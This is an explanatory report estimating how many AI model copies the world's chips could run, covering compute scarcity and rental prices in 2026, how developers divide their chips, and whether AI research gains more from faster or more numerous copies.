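Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia had sold 27,000 GB200 racks and 21,000 GB300 racks by the end of 2025, containing 3.4 million chips in total. Using the throughput per rack from its model of Kimi K2.6, it calculates that these racks could generate 20 billion tokens a second if every request had 8,000 tokens of input. With 25,000 tokens of input the total would be 6 billion, and with 128,000 it would be 500 million.

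At 35 tokens a second each, this is enough for about 570 million, 170 million or 14 million copies. The highest figure is probably too high. If each rack can run only 3,000 short-context copies, as SemiAnalysis's measurements suggest, it falls to about 140 million.

The lowest figure is probably too low for agents, because it leaves out KV cache reuse. With reuse, a rack can run about 800 agents, which makes about 38 million in total.

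But most agents would run a larger model than Kimi. Epoch AI's price comparison suggests that GPT-5.5 costs nearly four times as much to run per token, in which case existing hardware could run about 10 million agents.

These racks made up roughly 40% of the world's AI computing power at the time, so all chips together could have run up to 2.5 times as many copies if the rest were as good at running large models. Many of the others, however, were older chips with less memory and slower links. Epoch AI expects the world's capacity to run a model of fixed size to grow 3.4-fold a year, which would have more than doubled the original number of copies by autumn 2026.

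In October 2026, Jason Li estimated that the chip memory shipped through 2027 could support 33 to 171 million agents running frontier models at the same time, or billions running efficient open models. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* summarises the estimate, which combines the supply of chip memory with benchmarks and the hourly cost of running an agent. If the number of agents grew 3.4-fold a year from the 10 million above, it would reach about 115 million after two years, which is within Li's range. The agreement is encouraging but loose, because Li's estimate covers more than Nvidia's racks and frontier models may grow in the meantime.

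This method depends the least on guesses about the brain or human thought, and anyone can check it against benchmarks. However, it gives the number of copies of one model and doesn't measure how much work they would do. A developer also can't use all of these chips, because they belong to many companies and most are already in use.

### Why the answers differ so much

The estimates are easier to compare when each is divided by the amount of hardware it assumes. In the table, a GB200 or GB300 chip counts as 2.5 H100s because its eight-bit speed is 2.5 times that of an H100. Karnofsky's estimate is missing because it doesn't refer to actual chips.

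| Estimate | Hardware, as a number of H100s | Copies or workers | Per H100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| devrandom, Llama 3 70B | 24,000 | 1.6 million | 67 |
| Blackwell racks, 8,000 tokens of input | 8.5 million | 570 million | 67 |
| Blackwell racks, agents that reuse their caches | 8.5 million | 38 million | 4.5 |
| Blackwell racks, 128,000 tokens read from scratch | 8.5 million | 14 million | 1.7 |
| Epoch AI's digital workers | 480,000 | 7 million | 15 |
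| Brain at 10¹⁵ operations a second | 480,000 | 100,000 | 0.2 |
| Brain at 10²⁰ operations a second | 480,000 | 1 | 0.000002 |

Much of the spread between the first two rows and the rest of the literature comes from the stock of chips. The world's Blackwell racks are about 350 times as powerful as Meta's cluster, and the two estimates that look most different in total are the same per chip. (The exact match is a coincidence, since the model, the chips and the thinking speed all differ.)

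Token-based estimates of the number of copies per H100 vary by a factor of 40. Context length accounts for nearly all of this variation, and it matters more than the choice between counting a company's actual tokens and calculating how many its chips could produce.

The brain-based estimates are lower because they assume that each copy needs far more computing. A copy of Kimi K2.6 writing 35 tokens a second needs about 2 × 10¹² operations a second, excluding attention, which is roughly 1/450 of Carlsmith's figure for the brain. The upper rows of the table apply if human-level AI will resemble today's language models, and the lower rows apply if today's models lack something that only much more computing can supply.

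### Could the first human-level AI be too expensive to copy?

Ord's essay argues that even the token-based counts could be far too high for a future system. Until about 2024, developers improved models mainly by training them with more computing power. Since then, they have also improved them by running them for longer on each task. If a developer reaches human level by using 100 times as much computing power on every task, the same chips can handle only 1% as many tasks. GovAI's *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* repeats the argument.

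The chips could still run as many copies as before unless contexts grow, but each task would take a copy 100 times as long. In Epoch AI's terms, the number of digital workers would fall by a factor of 100.

Ord's rule of thumb is that each tenfold increase in computing per task improves a model about as much as a fivefold (10^0.7) increase in training. A developer who uses longer thinking to get the benefit of ten times the training therefore needs about 27 times the computing per task, so its hardware can do only about a 27th as many tasks.

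If the developer instead trains with ten times as much computing, it will typically use about three times as many weights and three times as much text. It will also need ten times as many chips to finish in the same time, and those chips can then run about three times as many copies as the old cluster could. After the same improvement in ability, one of the two developers could do about 85 times as many tasks at once as the other.

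Ord concludes that the first human-level systems might cost more than the people they could replace. If so, researchers would have time to study such a system, and governments would have time to see it demonstrated, before it transformed society. OpenAI's o3 is an example of an expensive breakthrough, as its best ARC-AGI score cost thousands of dollars per puzzle.

Epoch AI's estimate already includes some of the effect of using more computing per task, since GPT-5 used between 3 and 33 times as many tokens on METR's tasks as a person thinks in the same number of hours. A further hundredfold increase would reduce OpenAI's 7 million digital workers to 70,000, still about seven times the total staff of the leading AI companies, which Epoch AI puts at around 10,000. A 10,000-fold increase would leave 700. According to Ord, OpenAI has run o3 with 10,000 times as much computing as its smallest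 reasoning model, so an increase of that size is possible for single tasks.

Prices give a tighter limit. GPT-5 did an hour of programming work for $1 to $10, while Epoch AI puts a software engineer's pay for the hour at $50 to $100, so the model was 5 to 100 times cheaper. If a system needed 100 times as much computing for the same work, it would cost $100 to $1,000, and hiring the engineer would usually be cheaper. So Ord's scenario, in which a human-level AI exists but costs more than a person, doesn't require an extreme assumption.

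### How long would it stay expensive?

The usual reply is that such costs don't last. Ord has argued elsewhere that the cost of computing per task is a lasting burden, because a developer pays it at every use and can't spread it over many users, as it can with the cost of training. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* accepts that the cost recurs but says the price of any given level of ability falls quickly. According to Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*, the price per token at equal performance fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025, though the drop varied widely by task.

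How quickly a handicap of 100 disappears depends on what improves. If the stock of chips is fixed, only better models and software would help, and Gundlach and colleagues found that these bring a threefold improvement each year. *Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI Scaling Series* also uses a factor of 3 for algorithms and multiplies it by 1.4 for better hardware, which gives 4.2 a year, or tenfold every 1.6 years. If the world's capacity to run models keeps growing 3.4-fold a year and software also improves threefold a year, the number of workers grows about tenfold a year.

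| What improves | Gain per year | Years to make up a factor of 100 | Years to make up a factor of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software only, on the same chips | 3 times | 4.2 | 8.4 |
| Software and better chips for the same money | 4.2 times | 3.2 | 6.4 |
| Software and the growth of the world's chip stock | 10 times | 2.0 | 4.0 |

The reply and the objection are therefore compatible. Ord is describing the period just after the first human-level system appears, and that period would still have happened even if a few years of falling costs ended it. Two to four years is also a long time by the standards of many forecasters who expect rapid progress. The rates in the table could be wrong for a new kind of system, because they come from levels of ability that several companies had reached and were competing to offer more cheaply. A new system wouldn't face that competition at first. On the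 other hand, a few thousand expensive AI copies doing research might find savings faster than people have.

Researchers also dispute whether AI is heading for this situation. METR's measurements show that the length of the software tasks AI agents can do has grown exponentially. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, Ord asks how much of this growth came from developers spending more. Longer tasks take an AI more tokens and a person more hours, so the relevant number is the AI's cost divided by a person's cost for the same work. Ord found moderate evidence that the hourly cost of work at the edge of the models' abilities is rising exponentially.

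Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, reached the opposite conclusion. It compared successive leading models at the task length where each succeeds half the time, and found that the ratio of AI cost to human cost hadn't risen. Among the tasks that the models completed, longer ones didn't have higher ratios than shorter ones either.

Redwood then counted only the tasks that the models could do on a limited budget. Even with spending capped at 1/32 of the human cost, or about $1.60 to $3.10 for work that takes an engineer an hour, the length of those tasks still doubled roughly every three months.

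This is the best evidence against Ord's scenario, because it concerns each model's newest abilities rather than old abilities that have become cheaper. If the trend continued, the first human-level system would cost about 3% of a human wage, and OpenAI's 2025 hardware could run enough copies to do the work of millions of people. But METR's tasks are self-contained software problems, on which models improve unusually fast. The last skills to reach human level may be those that require a developer to pay for a lot of thinking, as OpenAI did with o3.

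## Is the hardware scarce, and how much of it goes to running copies?

AI chips were scarce for most of 2026, although small clusters became cheaper to rent in late November. Developers didn't have enough chips to serve all their customers, but they may still have had enough to run copies for their own use. OpenAI decides how to divide most of its chips. In 2025 it used about half of its computing power to run models and the rest for research and training.

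If buyers want more chips than sellers can supply, the price of renting chips should rise, even for old chips that would normally lose value. Companies that sell AI services should also ration them, because they have no more capacity to offer at the listed price. And some orders should stay unfilled for months or years, however much the buyer offers. Each of these signs can mislead on its own. For instance, a company may cap usage because it charges too little, or sign huge contracts because it fears a shortage that never comes.

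### How many chips developers have

At the end of 2025, the five largest developers together used the equivalent of about 6.1 million H100s. These are the estimates in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026):

| Developer | H100-equivalents, December 2025 | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000 to 2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000 to 2,549,000 |
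| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000 to 1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000 to 1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000 to 700,000 |

These are the chips each developer uses, whoever owns them. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of theirs. OpenAI's number is based on the electrical power of its data centres, which the company says rose from 0.6 gigawatts at the end of 2024 to 1.9 a year later. As a check, Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) also works backwards from OpenAI's cloud bill of $16.3 billion and gets almost the same result, 1.64 million. Anthropic's number is less certain, because it relies on what OpenAI told its investors about a rival. (The 1.1 million H100s in the estimate of OpenAI's digital workers is close to the average for 2025, since OpenAI had only about 390,000 at the start of the year.)

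Chip companies had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by then, and perhaps 16 million of them were running. The five developers therefore used less than half of the world's AI computing power. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), the rest probably went to smaller developers, open models, recommendation systems, image generation and other uses. A rich developer can outbid these users, so it can get more chips even when chip companies can't make more.

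OpenAI's computing power can't outgrow the world's forever. It has grown about fourfold a year, while the world's has tripled each year. If OpenAI and Anthropic together started with 20% of the world's total, and both companies kept growing fourfold a year while the total tripled, they would have 40% after two and a half years and about 80% after five. From then on, they could grow only about as fast as chip production.

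The world's computing capacity may be growing faster for agents than for other uses. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that capacity was growing 3.4-fold a year, based on growth in arithmetic capacity. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a newer finding, from November, that the capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while arithmetic capacity grew 2.6-fold. The newer measure also counts memory and the links between chips, and agents with long contexts depend heavily on both.

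### What holds production back

An AI chip consists of a processor and stacks of high-bandwidth memory, which a factory joins in a step called advanced packaging. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025, Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used more than 90% of the world's supply of this memory and packaging, but about 12% of its production of the most advanced processors. Factories could therefore make more AI processors by making fewer chips for phones and computers, but there is little high-bandwidth memory or advanced packaging left to divert.

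Memory is probably the tightest of the three. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) calls it perhaps the most binding constraint as of late 2025. Memory makes up 63% of the cost of an AI chip's components, up from 52% in early 2024. Micron, one of only three big producers, has sold more than three quarters of its output for fiscal 2027, according to the Bulgarian news site Fakti.bg. Coherent, which makes optical links for data centres, has sold nearly all of its capacity for 2027. Late buyers can't easily get these parts at any price, and new factories take years to build. *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, concluded in May that chip production had become a binding constraint on the growth of computing power.

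Electricity limits how soon finished chips can start work. Tom Brown, Anthropic's chief compute officer, complained in September of a "huge shortage of the power and labor" that AI needs. The Indian Express reports that a company building a data centre for Anthropic in New York State had to compete for electricians with the owners of a football stadium. Anthropic first wanted sites larger than 200 megawatts but now considers some as small as 50. Tangermann's *OpenAI’s Latest Thing It’s Bragging About Is Actually Kind of Sad* cited reports in April that about half of the data centres due to open in the United States were late or cancelled, partly because electrical components were scarce.

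So far, money has been less of a problem for the leading developers. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traced nearly $50 billion of debt funding a building programme that Anthropic announced when its annualised revenue was under $9 billion. About $34.5 billion of the debt pays for Google's TPUs and $15.2 billion for five data centres. Most of the TPU lenders accepted 5.75% interest because Broadcom, which helps make the chips, promised to cover most of their losses if Anthropic stopped paying. Lenders without that promise wanted 8.5%.

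Smaller companies find it harder to borrow. CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, owed $846 million in interest for the third quarter of 2026. After a panel with executives from CoreWeave and two similar companies, The Information described capital as the main bottleneck, but these companies rely heavily on borrowing and may not be typical. Finance could still become the limit for everyone. In June, Epoch AI projected that capital spending by five of the largest cloud companies would exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter.

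### Is demand growing faster than supply?

In May 2026, Epoch AI compared supply with several rough indicators of demand. The number of tokens Google processes had grown about tenfold in a year. Exponential View, a research firm, estimated that all providers together processed 40 quadrillion tokens a quarter, about 5 billion a second, and that this total was also growing about tenfold a year. Capacity to run a model of fixed size was growing only 3.4-fold a year.

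Epoch AI also estimated how many tokens software engineers would need if they all used AI as heavily as those at the biggest technology companies. Apple reportedly lets some engineers spend up to $300 a day on tokens, which buys about 5 million output tokens from Claude Opus 4.7 or 25 million from Kimi K2.6. Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in a month, which Epoch AI converts to about a million output tokens per person per day. At these rates, the roughly 14 million engineers worldwide who use AI daily would need between 200 million and 4 billion output tokens a second. The world's Blackwell racks could generate 500 million a second for requests with long contexts.

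These figures are weak evidence of a shortage. The tokens Google has processed are demand it has already met. If tokens processed grew tenfold while hardware capacity grew 3.4-fold, providers must have already had spare chips or got more tokens out of each chip, perhaps by using smaller models or better software. The totals also probably mix input with output, and if they include the cached transcripts that agents resend with every call, they overstate the growth in work. Apple's $300 is a limit for some engineers, so the average is presumably lower.

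The comparison also ignores price. People use more tokens when tokens get cheaper, and a shortage depends on how many they want at the current price. Gundlach and colleagues found a threefold yearly gain from better models and software. With that gain, providers could meet a tenfold rise in demand, but only from customers who keep using models of the same ability. Customers who always want the best model benefit little from these savings. Epoch AI therefore expects the shortage to be worst for leading models and long contexts, and expects other users to move to smaller models.

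### Rationing and advance orders

Anthropic is the clearest case of rationing. In 2025, its coding agent, Claude Code, became so popular that the company limited free use of its products and raised some prices. By spring 2026, paying subscribers also faced message caps, tighter limits at peak hours and time limits on coding sessions, according to Tom's Hardware's *Musk's Colossus 1 AI supercomputer's inefficient mixed-architecture design*.

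In May, Anthropic rented all of Colossus 1, a SpaceX data centre in Memphis with over 220,000 Nvidia chips. It then doubled Claude Code's five-hour usage limits, removed the peak-hour reductions and let developers make many more requests (HotHardware, *Anthropic Inks Massive SpaceX Compute Deal Ahead of $2 Trillion IPO*, 2026). The timing strongly suggests that a lack of chips had caused the limits. If Anthropic had only wanted to push customers towards more expensive plans, it would have had no reason to relax the limits when it got more chips.

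OpenAI called computing power "a product constraint" in a memo that spring, though it was boasting at the time that it had more than Anthropic. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported that the large cloud companies would spend nearly $700 billion in 2026 and still not meet full demand, partly because some of that money was for capacity that would open later.

Anthropic has since committed $895.4 billion to computing power and chips through 2045, according to the prospectus for its stock market listing. Its computing bill was nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, so the commitments equal about 22 years of spending at that rate. The commitments include $121.3 billion for Google, $120.5 billion for SpaceX, $110 billion for Amazon and $44.9 billion for Microsoft. Anthropic expected to have more than 3.5 gigawatts of computing capacity in 2026, up from about 1.4 at the end of 2025,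 and to double that in 2027.

Anthropic's large orders mainly show how much capacity it expects to need. The Indian Express describes them as commitments that the company largely can't back out of, but Anthropic can end the SpaceX contract with 90 days' notice. Its search for capacity is better evidence of a shortage. It rented from a competitor, hired former cryptocurrency miners to build data centres and looked into converting old coal plants. It probably wouldn't have done all this if Amazon and Google could have supplied everything it wanted.

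### Rents through 2026

Silicon Data and Ornn, two companies that track chip rental prices, both recorded a sharp rise in 2026. The dollar figures for January and August come from Silicon Data, as reported in *算力仍缺、輝達舊款GPU 租賃價不降反升* (2026) on the Taiwanese site 聯合新聞網, and the rest come from Ornn.

| Time | H100 | H200 | B200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | just under $2 an hour | | just under $5 an hour |
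| Lowest point, first quarter | about 23% below January | | about 23% below January |
| Early August | nearly $3 | | $5.50 to $5.80 |
| Late October | 35 or 54% above January | 143 or 160% above January | 111 or 120% above January |
| Late November | | $6.53, 16% below its peak | about 9% below its peak |

Each chip has two October figures because news reports of the same data disagree. For the H200, the Russian report *ИИ возвращает в строй старые видеокарты Nvidia* (2026) gives 143%, while Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* gives 160%. According to Asianet Newsable, figures from 9 to 143% measure how far rents exceeded the level expected if chips lost value steadily over six years. The two companies' data also don't match well enough to combine into one series.

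Rental prices for AI chips fell early in the year, when supply must have been growing faster than demand, and then rose from about April. An H100, a chip from 2022, cost more to rent in October than in January, although much better chips had come onto the market. Even the A100, released in 2020, became slightly more expensive to rent.

These rents apply to new contracts. Customers who agreed to fixed prices in earlier years now pay less than the market rate, and OpenAI reportedly rents most of its chips on long contracts. The table therefore shows what a developer would pay for an extra chip, which may be much more than it pays for the chips it already rents.

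### Chips handed back

In late November, SemiAnalysis reported that the rental market was cooling, according to Sen's Benzinga article *Elon Musk's SpaceX Slashes Nvidia Blackwell GPU Rental Rates*. SpaceX had cut the rent for small clusters of Blackwell chips from about $15 an hour per chip to between $10 and $12. Anthropic would not renew its lease on about 50,000 H200s, and SpaceX was offering them to other customers for early 2027 at around $5 an hour, below the market price of $6.53. None of the companies responded to Benzinga's questions.

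Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, effectively confirmed the price cut but disputed what it meant. According to the Chinese site IT之家's *马斯克再谈 SpaceX 算力对外租赁，嘲讽对手是“伪超大规模厂商* (2026), he said rents were falling for clusters of fewer than about 5,000 chips and rising for large clusters suited to training. He also said Anthropic and Google wanted to rent more. Earlier that month, Anthropic's executives had told analysts that the SpaceX agreement would not run past mid-2027. Musk has an interest in saying that demand is strong, and Anthropic may want a better price, so neither statement settles whether the hardware is scarce.

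The 50,000 chips are too few to show that Anthropic has more computing power than it needs. An H200 does as much arithmetic as an H100, so the 50,000 chips equal about 4% of the computing power Anthropic used at the end of 2025, and Anthropic has added much more since. A company that plans to double its capacity might well give up older chips as newer ones arrive.

Falling rents are better evidence that the shortage is easing. Rent for the B300, one of Nvidia's newest chips, has fallen 24% since mid-October, according to Ornn's figures in the newsletter post *AI* (Parekh, 2026). Rents for the H200 and B200 fell 16% and 9% respectively, but they had at least doubled between January and October, so they were still about twice as high as in January.

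Supply will probably keep growing. JPMorgan estimated in June that shipments of AI chips would rise from 16.3 million in 2026 to 23.3 million in 2027. New American rules stop Chinese companies from using advanced chips in Southeast Asian data centres, which may free some of those chips for other customers.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has said that chip supply was still behind demand in the short term, but he has warned that chipmakers may face a surplus later. In Fakti.bg's paraphrase, he said that several chipmakers expect OpenAI, Anthropic and a few others to buy huge volumes, and that they may be counting on the same orders. If a developer will need a million chips and three suppliers each plan to sell it a million, the suppliers will have to find other buyers for two million.

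### What developers use their chips for

A developer uses its chips mainly to train new models, test research ideas in experiments, run models for customers, and run copies, including research agents, for its own staff. Published estimates usually combine some of these uses.

In its September estimate, Epoch AI divides OpenAI's 2025 compute roughly evenly between running models for users and all research and training. This fits its earlier figure of 44% for running models. In 2024, research and training had a larger share, and most of that went to experiments and other research rather than the final training of models OpenAI released.

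Anthropic also spent more than half of its computing budget on research and training in 2025. Epoch AI estimates that about 10% of its computing power served customers who reached Claude through Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and that these customers brought in 20 to 25% of its revenue from running models. If its other customers needed as much computing power per dollar of revenue, serving all customers took 40 to 50% of its computing power.

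Google DeepMind and Meta's AI lab also have to share chips with the rest of their companies. About half of Google's computing power for machine learning goes to its cloud business, which rents chips to outsiders, including Anthropic. In mid-2025, Meta used about half of its own computing power for the systems that choose which posts and advertisements users see.

None of these estimates shows how much computing power goes to a developer's own agents, but Meta's 60 trillion tokens a month allow a rough calculation for one company. If there are 25 input tokens for each output token, as Epoch AI assumes, Meta's staff received about 890,000 output tokens a second. That is the output of about 25,000 copies writing at 35 tokens a second. Seven GB200 racks running Kimi K2.6 could produce that many tokens, according to Epoch AI's throughput figures.

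Seven racks is certainly too few. If the model needs four times as much computing power to run as Kimi, and real racks achieve only a quarter of the calculated throughput, the same work would take about 110 racks. That is still only 2% of the computing power that Meta's AI lab had at the end of 2025, but the share could rise quickly. If staff's token use grew tenfold each year and the lab's computing power grew fourfold, the share would reach 5% after one year and 12 or 13% after two.

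### Why a shortage for customers need not limit internal copies

When a developer can't serve everyone, it chooses which users to limit. In 2025, Anthropic restricted its free users while using more than half of its computing budget for research and training. It could have moved some of those chips to customers but kept them for its own work. A developer that wanted more research agents could likewise use its chips to run them instead of serving more customers.

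An AI company could run many agents of its own without taking much hardware from customers. One percent of OpenAI's chips at the end of 2025 equals about 17,400 H100s. At 4.5 agents per H100, the estimate for Kimi K2.6 when agents reuse their caches, those chips could run 78,000 agents. If the model needed four times as much hardware per agent, they could run about 20,000, which is twice Epoch AI's figure for the total staff of the leading AI companies.

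Some chips are also better suited to running copies than to other work. Tom's Hardware suggests that Colossus 1 was inefficient for training because it mixes several types of chip, and Anthropic uses it to serve Claude instead. Training a large model requires thousands of similar chips with fast links between them, but a copy of Kimi K2.6 needs at most one rack. If Musk is right that rents are falling only for clusters of under 5,000 chips, the capacity getting cheaper is the kind that can run copies. A cluster of 5,000 Blackwell chips in racks could run about 55,000 agents on Kimi K2.6. At SpaceX's new price of $10 to $12 per chip an hour, each agent would cost about a dollar an hour.

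Anthropic's tighter limits at peak hours also suggest that it had quieter hours, which research agents could fill without displacing customers.

Not all of a developer's chips are available in this way. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models for its own customers on chips that OpenAI doesn't control. Epoch AI thinks these chips could add as much as 25% to the computing power that OpenAI rents for itself. Brown calls computing power the bottleneck for all of Anthropic's progress, so the shortage affects research too.

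A shortage also makes internal copies more expensive, because the developer could sell the same capacity to waiting customers. At Opus 5's standard prices, a busy agent brings in about $46 an hour. If Anthropic had to turn away customers to run 10,000 such agents around the clock for its own research, it would lose about $4 billion of revenue a year, equal to a tenth of what it spends on computing. If the chips would otherwise be idle, the agents would cost little more than the electricity they use.

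## Does research gain more from faster copies or from more copies?

Research gains more from faster copies when each step depends on the one before, and more from extra copies when the work divides into independent parts. Most projects contain both kinds of work, so the best choice is usually a compromise between speed and number. The right balance depends on how much hardware extra speed takes and on how quickly the benefit of adding copies shrinks, which nobody has measured well for AI researchers.

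### The choice in AI 2027

In Dean's compute forecast for AI 2027, 1,000 hypothetical chips could run either 440,000 copies at 45 tokens a second or 1,000 copies at 1,350. Making the copies 30 times as fast would cut total output by 93%, from 19.8 million tokens a second to 1.35 million.

For the slow copies, each chip holds 5 terabytes of weights and has 11 terabytes for KV caches. Dean assumes 20,000 tokens of context per copy, which take up 25 gigabytes, so 440 caches fit. In each step, the chip reads all 16 terabytes and writes one token for every copy. It can do 45 steps a second. For the fast copies, ten chips share one set of weights and serve only ten copies. Together they have ten times the bandwidth of one chip and read only 5.3 terabytes per step, so they can do 1,350 steps a second. Output falls so far because each reading of the weights now produces 10 tokens instead of 440.

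Dean expects the leading company to choose a point in between. In early 2027, it would have 4,000 of these chips for research agents and run 300,000 copies at 230 tokens a second, about 17 times human thinking speed by Dean's convention. These copies would be five times as fast as the slowest ones, while each thousand chips would produce 17 million tokens a second, 13% less than with the slowest copies. Dean's formulas give this result if each group of four chips shares one set of weights and serves 300 copies.

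Dean's estimate of the output lost by running copies faster is low only because he largely leaves out the time chips spend exchanging data, which he expects to matter little. On GB200 racks serving Kimi models, SemiAnalysis measured a 92% fall in output per chip when each copy ran 2.2 times as fast.

Dean gives two estimates of the number and speed of AI copies in late 2027. His summary has about a million copies at 50 times human speed, or about 670 tokens a second each. His detailed table has 600,000 copies at 430 tokens a second. Total output is 2.6 times as high in the summary, although both estimates use 6% of the company's computing power. He doesn't calculate which mix of speed and numbers is best for research. He describes a roughly even preference for the two as naive speculation, and expects developers to lean towards speed in 2028, when extra copies add less and new hardware is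 widely used.

### Steps that must follow one another

The usual argument for speed starts from Amdahl's law, which computer engineers use to work out how much a task gains from extra processors. Some of the work is serial, meaning that each step needs the result of the one before. If the rest divides perfectly among the copies, then

**speed-up = 1 ÷ (serial share + remaining share ÷ number of copies).**

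Suppose a project would take one copy 100 days, including 20 days of serial steps. Ten copies would finish it in 28 days and a thousand copies in just over 20. Adding more copies could never bring the time below 20 days, but a single copy running six times as fast would need only 17.

Liu, Preechakul and colleagues, in *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis*, argue that reasoning and decision making need more serial computation, and that extra parallel computation can't replace it. They point out that computer scientists have known for decades of problems that are hard to split into parts that run in parallel. They also reinterpret several advances in AI, such as letting models write out their reasoning, as ways of adding serial computation. Their argument is about computation in general, so it supports the case for faster researchers only by analogy.

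Research outside the computer has serial steps too. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, gives the example of engineers trying to double a robot factory's productivity. However many engineers join the team, they can't do it in ten minutes, because they have to find improvements, install them and then test them, probably several times.

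Fewer copies also need less coordination. Ten copies form 45 pairs that might need to exchange results, while a thousand form almost half a million. As Trammell notes, a million AI researchers are useful only if they can avoid repeating each other's work, learn from each other's results and fit their findings together.

Serial steps matter most when AI systems help to build their successors. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, calls the time each round of this loop takes the generation time. Some forecasters' equations allow capability to rise without limit by a fixed date. Ord shows that this can't happen unless the generation time shrinks towards zero, no matter how much each generation improves on the last. Extra copies can make each improvement larger and share some of the work within a generation, but faster copies also shorten the serial thinking that can't be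 shared.

Amdahl's law limits the value of speed as well, because faster thinking shortens only the thinking part of a project. *Amdahl's law and agentic coding* gives the example of a cook who prepares ingredients 15 times as fast but serves the meal only 23% sooner, because the food still has to cook. In research, the wait is often for an experiment. In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026), three AI agents spent 67 to 83% of their time on the experimental stage of each project. If all of that was waiting, infinitely fast thinking would have made the projects only 1.2 to 1.5 times as fast. The true limit is somewhat higher, because the agents spent part of this stage correcting their own work.

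In *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026), queues and training runs took up about 90% of the time in a several-week programme. But the agent could run only one job at a time. A second copy could have developed another idea during the wait, if it had chips to test the idea on.

People can be the slow step too. In a mathematical model, Liang (2026) treats the share of a task that needs human judgment as serial work that AI can't remove. Better agents then reduce the human effort needed for a task of a given size, but that effort still grows in proportion to task size. A developer whose staff must approve every decision would gain little from either faster copies or more copies.

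### Work that divides into parts

A developer with more copies can also take on more projects. *Amdahl, Gustafson, coding agents, and you* (2026) cites the computer scientist John Gustafson's observation that people use bigger computers to solve bigger problems, not just to solve their old ones faster. Bigger problems also tend to be easier to divide. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) describes a hypothetical developer that runs agents on a hundred scientific fields before each new model, with the instruction to "make important progress". A serial step in one field wouldn't delay work in the others.

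Some single projects also divide very well among many copies. In one, 1,000 agents took 30 hours to translate a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into computer-checkable form. One agent would have needed more than three years to do as much work at the same speed, and about three months at 14 times that speed, the most that OpenAI claims for its Ultrafast mode. In 2026, porting Bun, a program that runs JavaScript, to the programming language Rust took 11 days with about 50 workflows in parallel. In both projects, the agents had a finished original to work from and an automatic way of testing each piece, whereas researchers looking for a new idea have neither.

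More copies also help when success depends on luck. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, then 100 independent attempts have a 63% chance of at least one success, and 500 have a 99% chance. Only the total number of attempts matters, and the same chips generate more tokens in total when each copy runs slowly, so slower copies are better here.

This argument holds only if the right answer can be recognised and the attempts are independent. Copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. Trammell suggests that Einstein and Bohr, who thought differently, may have advanced quantum mechanics faster than a hundred copies of Einstein would have. The gains can also shrink as the number of attempts grows. When OpenAI's o3 made about 170 times as many attempts at each ARC-AGI puzzle, the share of puzzles it got wrong fell only from 24% to 12.5%.

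### When speed wins

A simple formula puts speed and numbers on the same scale:

**progress = speed × copies^λ**

The parallel exponent λ measures how well the work divides among copies. If λ is 1, twice as many copies make twice as much progress. At 0.5, a hundred times as many copies make ten times as much progress, and at 0, extra copies add nothing. Speed needs no such exponent, because researchers who do everything twice as fast finish in half the time.

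Now suppose that a fast copy runs s times as fast as a slow one and takes h times as much hardware. The same chips can then run only 1/h as many copies, so progress changes by a factor of s ÷ h^λ. Speed wins if

**λ < log s ÷ log h.**

The table applies this rule to several cases of running fewer copies at higher speed. The break-even values are a new calculation and don't come from the published forecasts. The last two columns give the fast copies' progress relative to that of the slow copies the same chips could run.

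| Exchange | Speed | Hardware per copy | Speed wins if λ is below | Progress at λ = 0.7 | Progress at λ = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's fast mode, if hardware follows current prices | 2.5 times | 5 times | 0.57 | 0.81 | 1.3 |
| Anthropic's fast mode, at the original premium | 2.5 times | 15 times | 0.34 | 0.38 | 0.85 |
| Kimi on GB200 racks, from 64 to 141 tokens a second | 2.2 times | 27 times | 0.24 | 0.22 | 0.59 |
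| AI 2027, from the slowest copies to the fastest | 30 times | 440 times | 0.56 | 0.42 | 2.6 |
| AI 2027, from the slowest copies to Dean's choice for early 2027 | 5.1 times | 5.9 times | 0.92 | 1.5 | 2.5 |

Comparing only the extremes in the AI 2027 rows is misleading. At λ = 0.7, the fastest copies make less than half as much progress as the slowest, but the copies at Dean's chosen point make 50% more than the slowest. By the same formula, that point gives more progress than either extreme for any λ between about 0.41 and 0.92. Dean's even split is therefore reasonable under his own hardware assumptions, though he presents it as a guess.

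According to the formula, a developer should keep making copies faster as long as 1% more speed takes less than 1/λ percent more hardware per copy. If λ is 0.5, the limit is 2%. In the Kimi benchmark, each extra 1% of speed between 64 and 141 tokens a second took about 4% more hardware per copy on average, so the speedup is worthwhile only if λ is below about 0.24. A developer starting from a slower speed might find the first doubling well worth the extra hardware.

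The formula overstates the benefit of speed when copies have to wait. If half of a project's time goes on experiments that don't get faster, copies that think 2.5 times as fast finish the project only 1.4 times as fast. If that speedup takes five times the hardware per copy, the break-even value drops from 0.57 to 0.22.

### How quickly extra copies lose value

Economists who study innovation call the loss from adding researchers the stepping-on-toes effect. In the standard model, which Ord traces to the economist Charles Jones in 1995, the number of researchers is raised to the power λ, which is usually at most 1. Published values of λ vary widely, and most are assumptions rather than measurements of AI.

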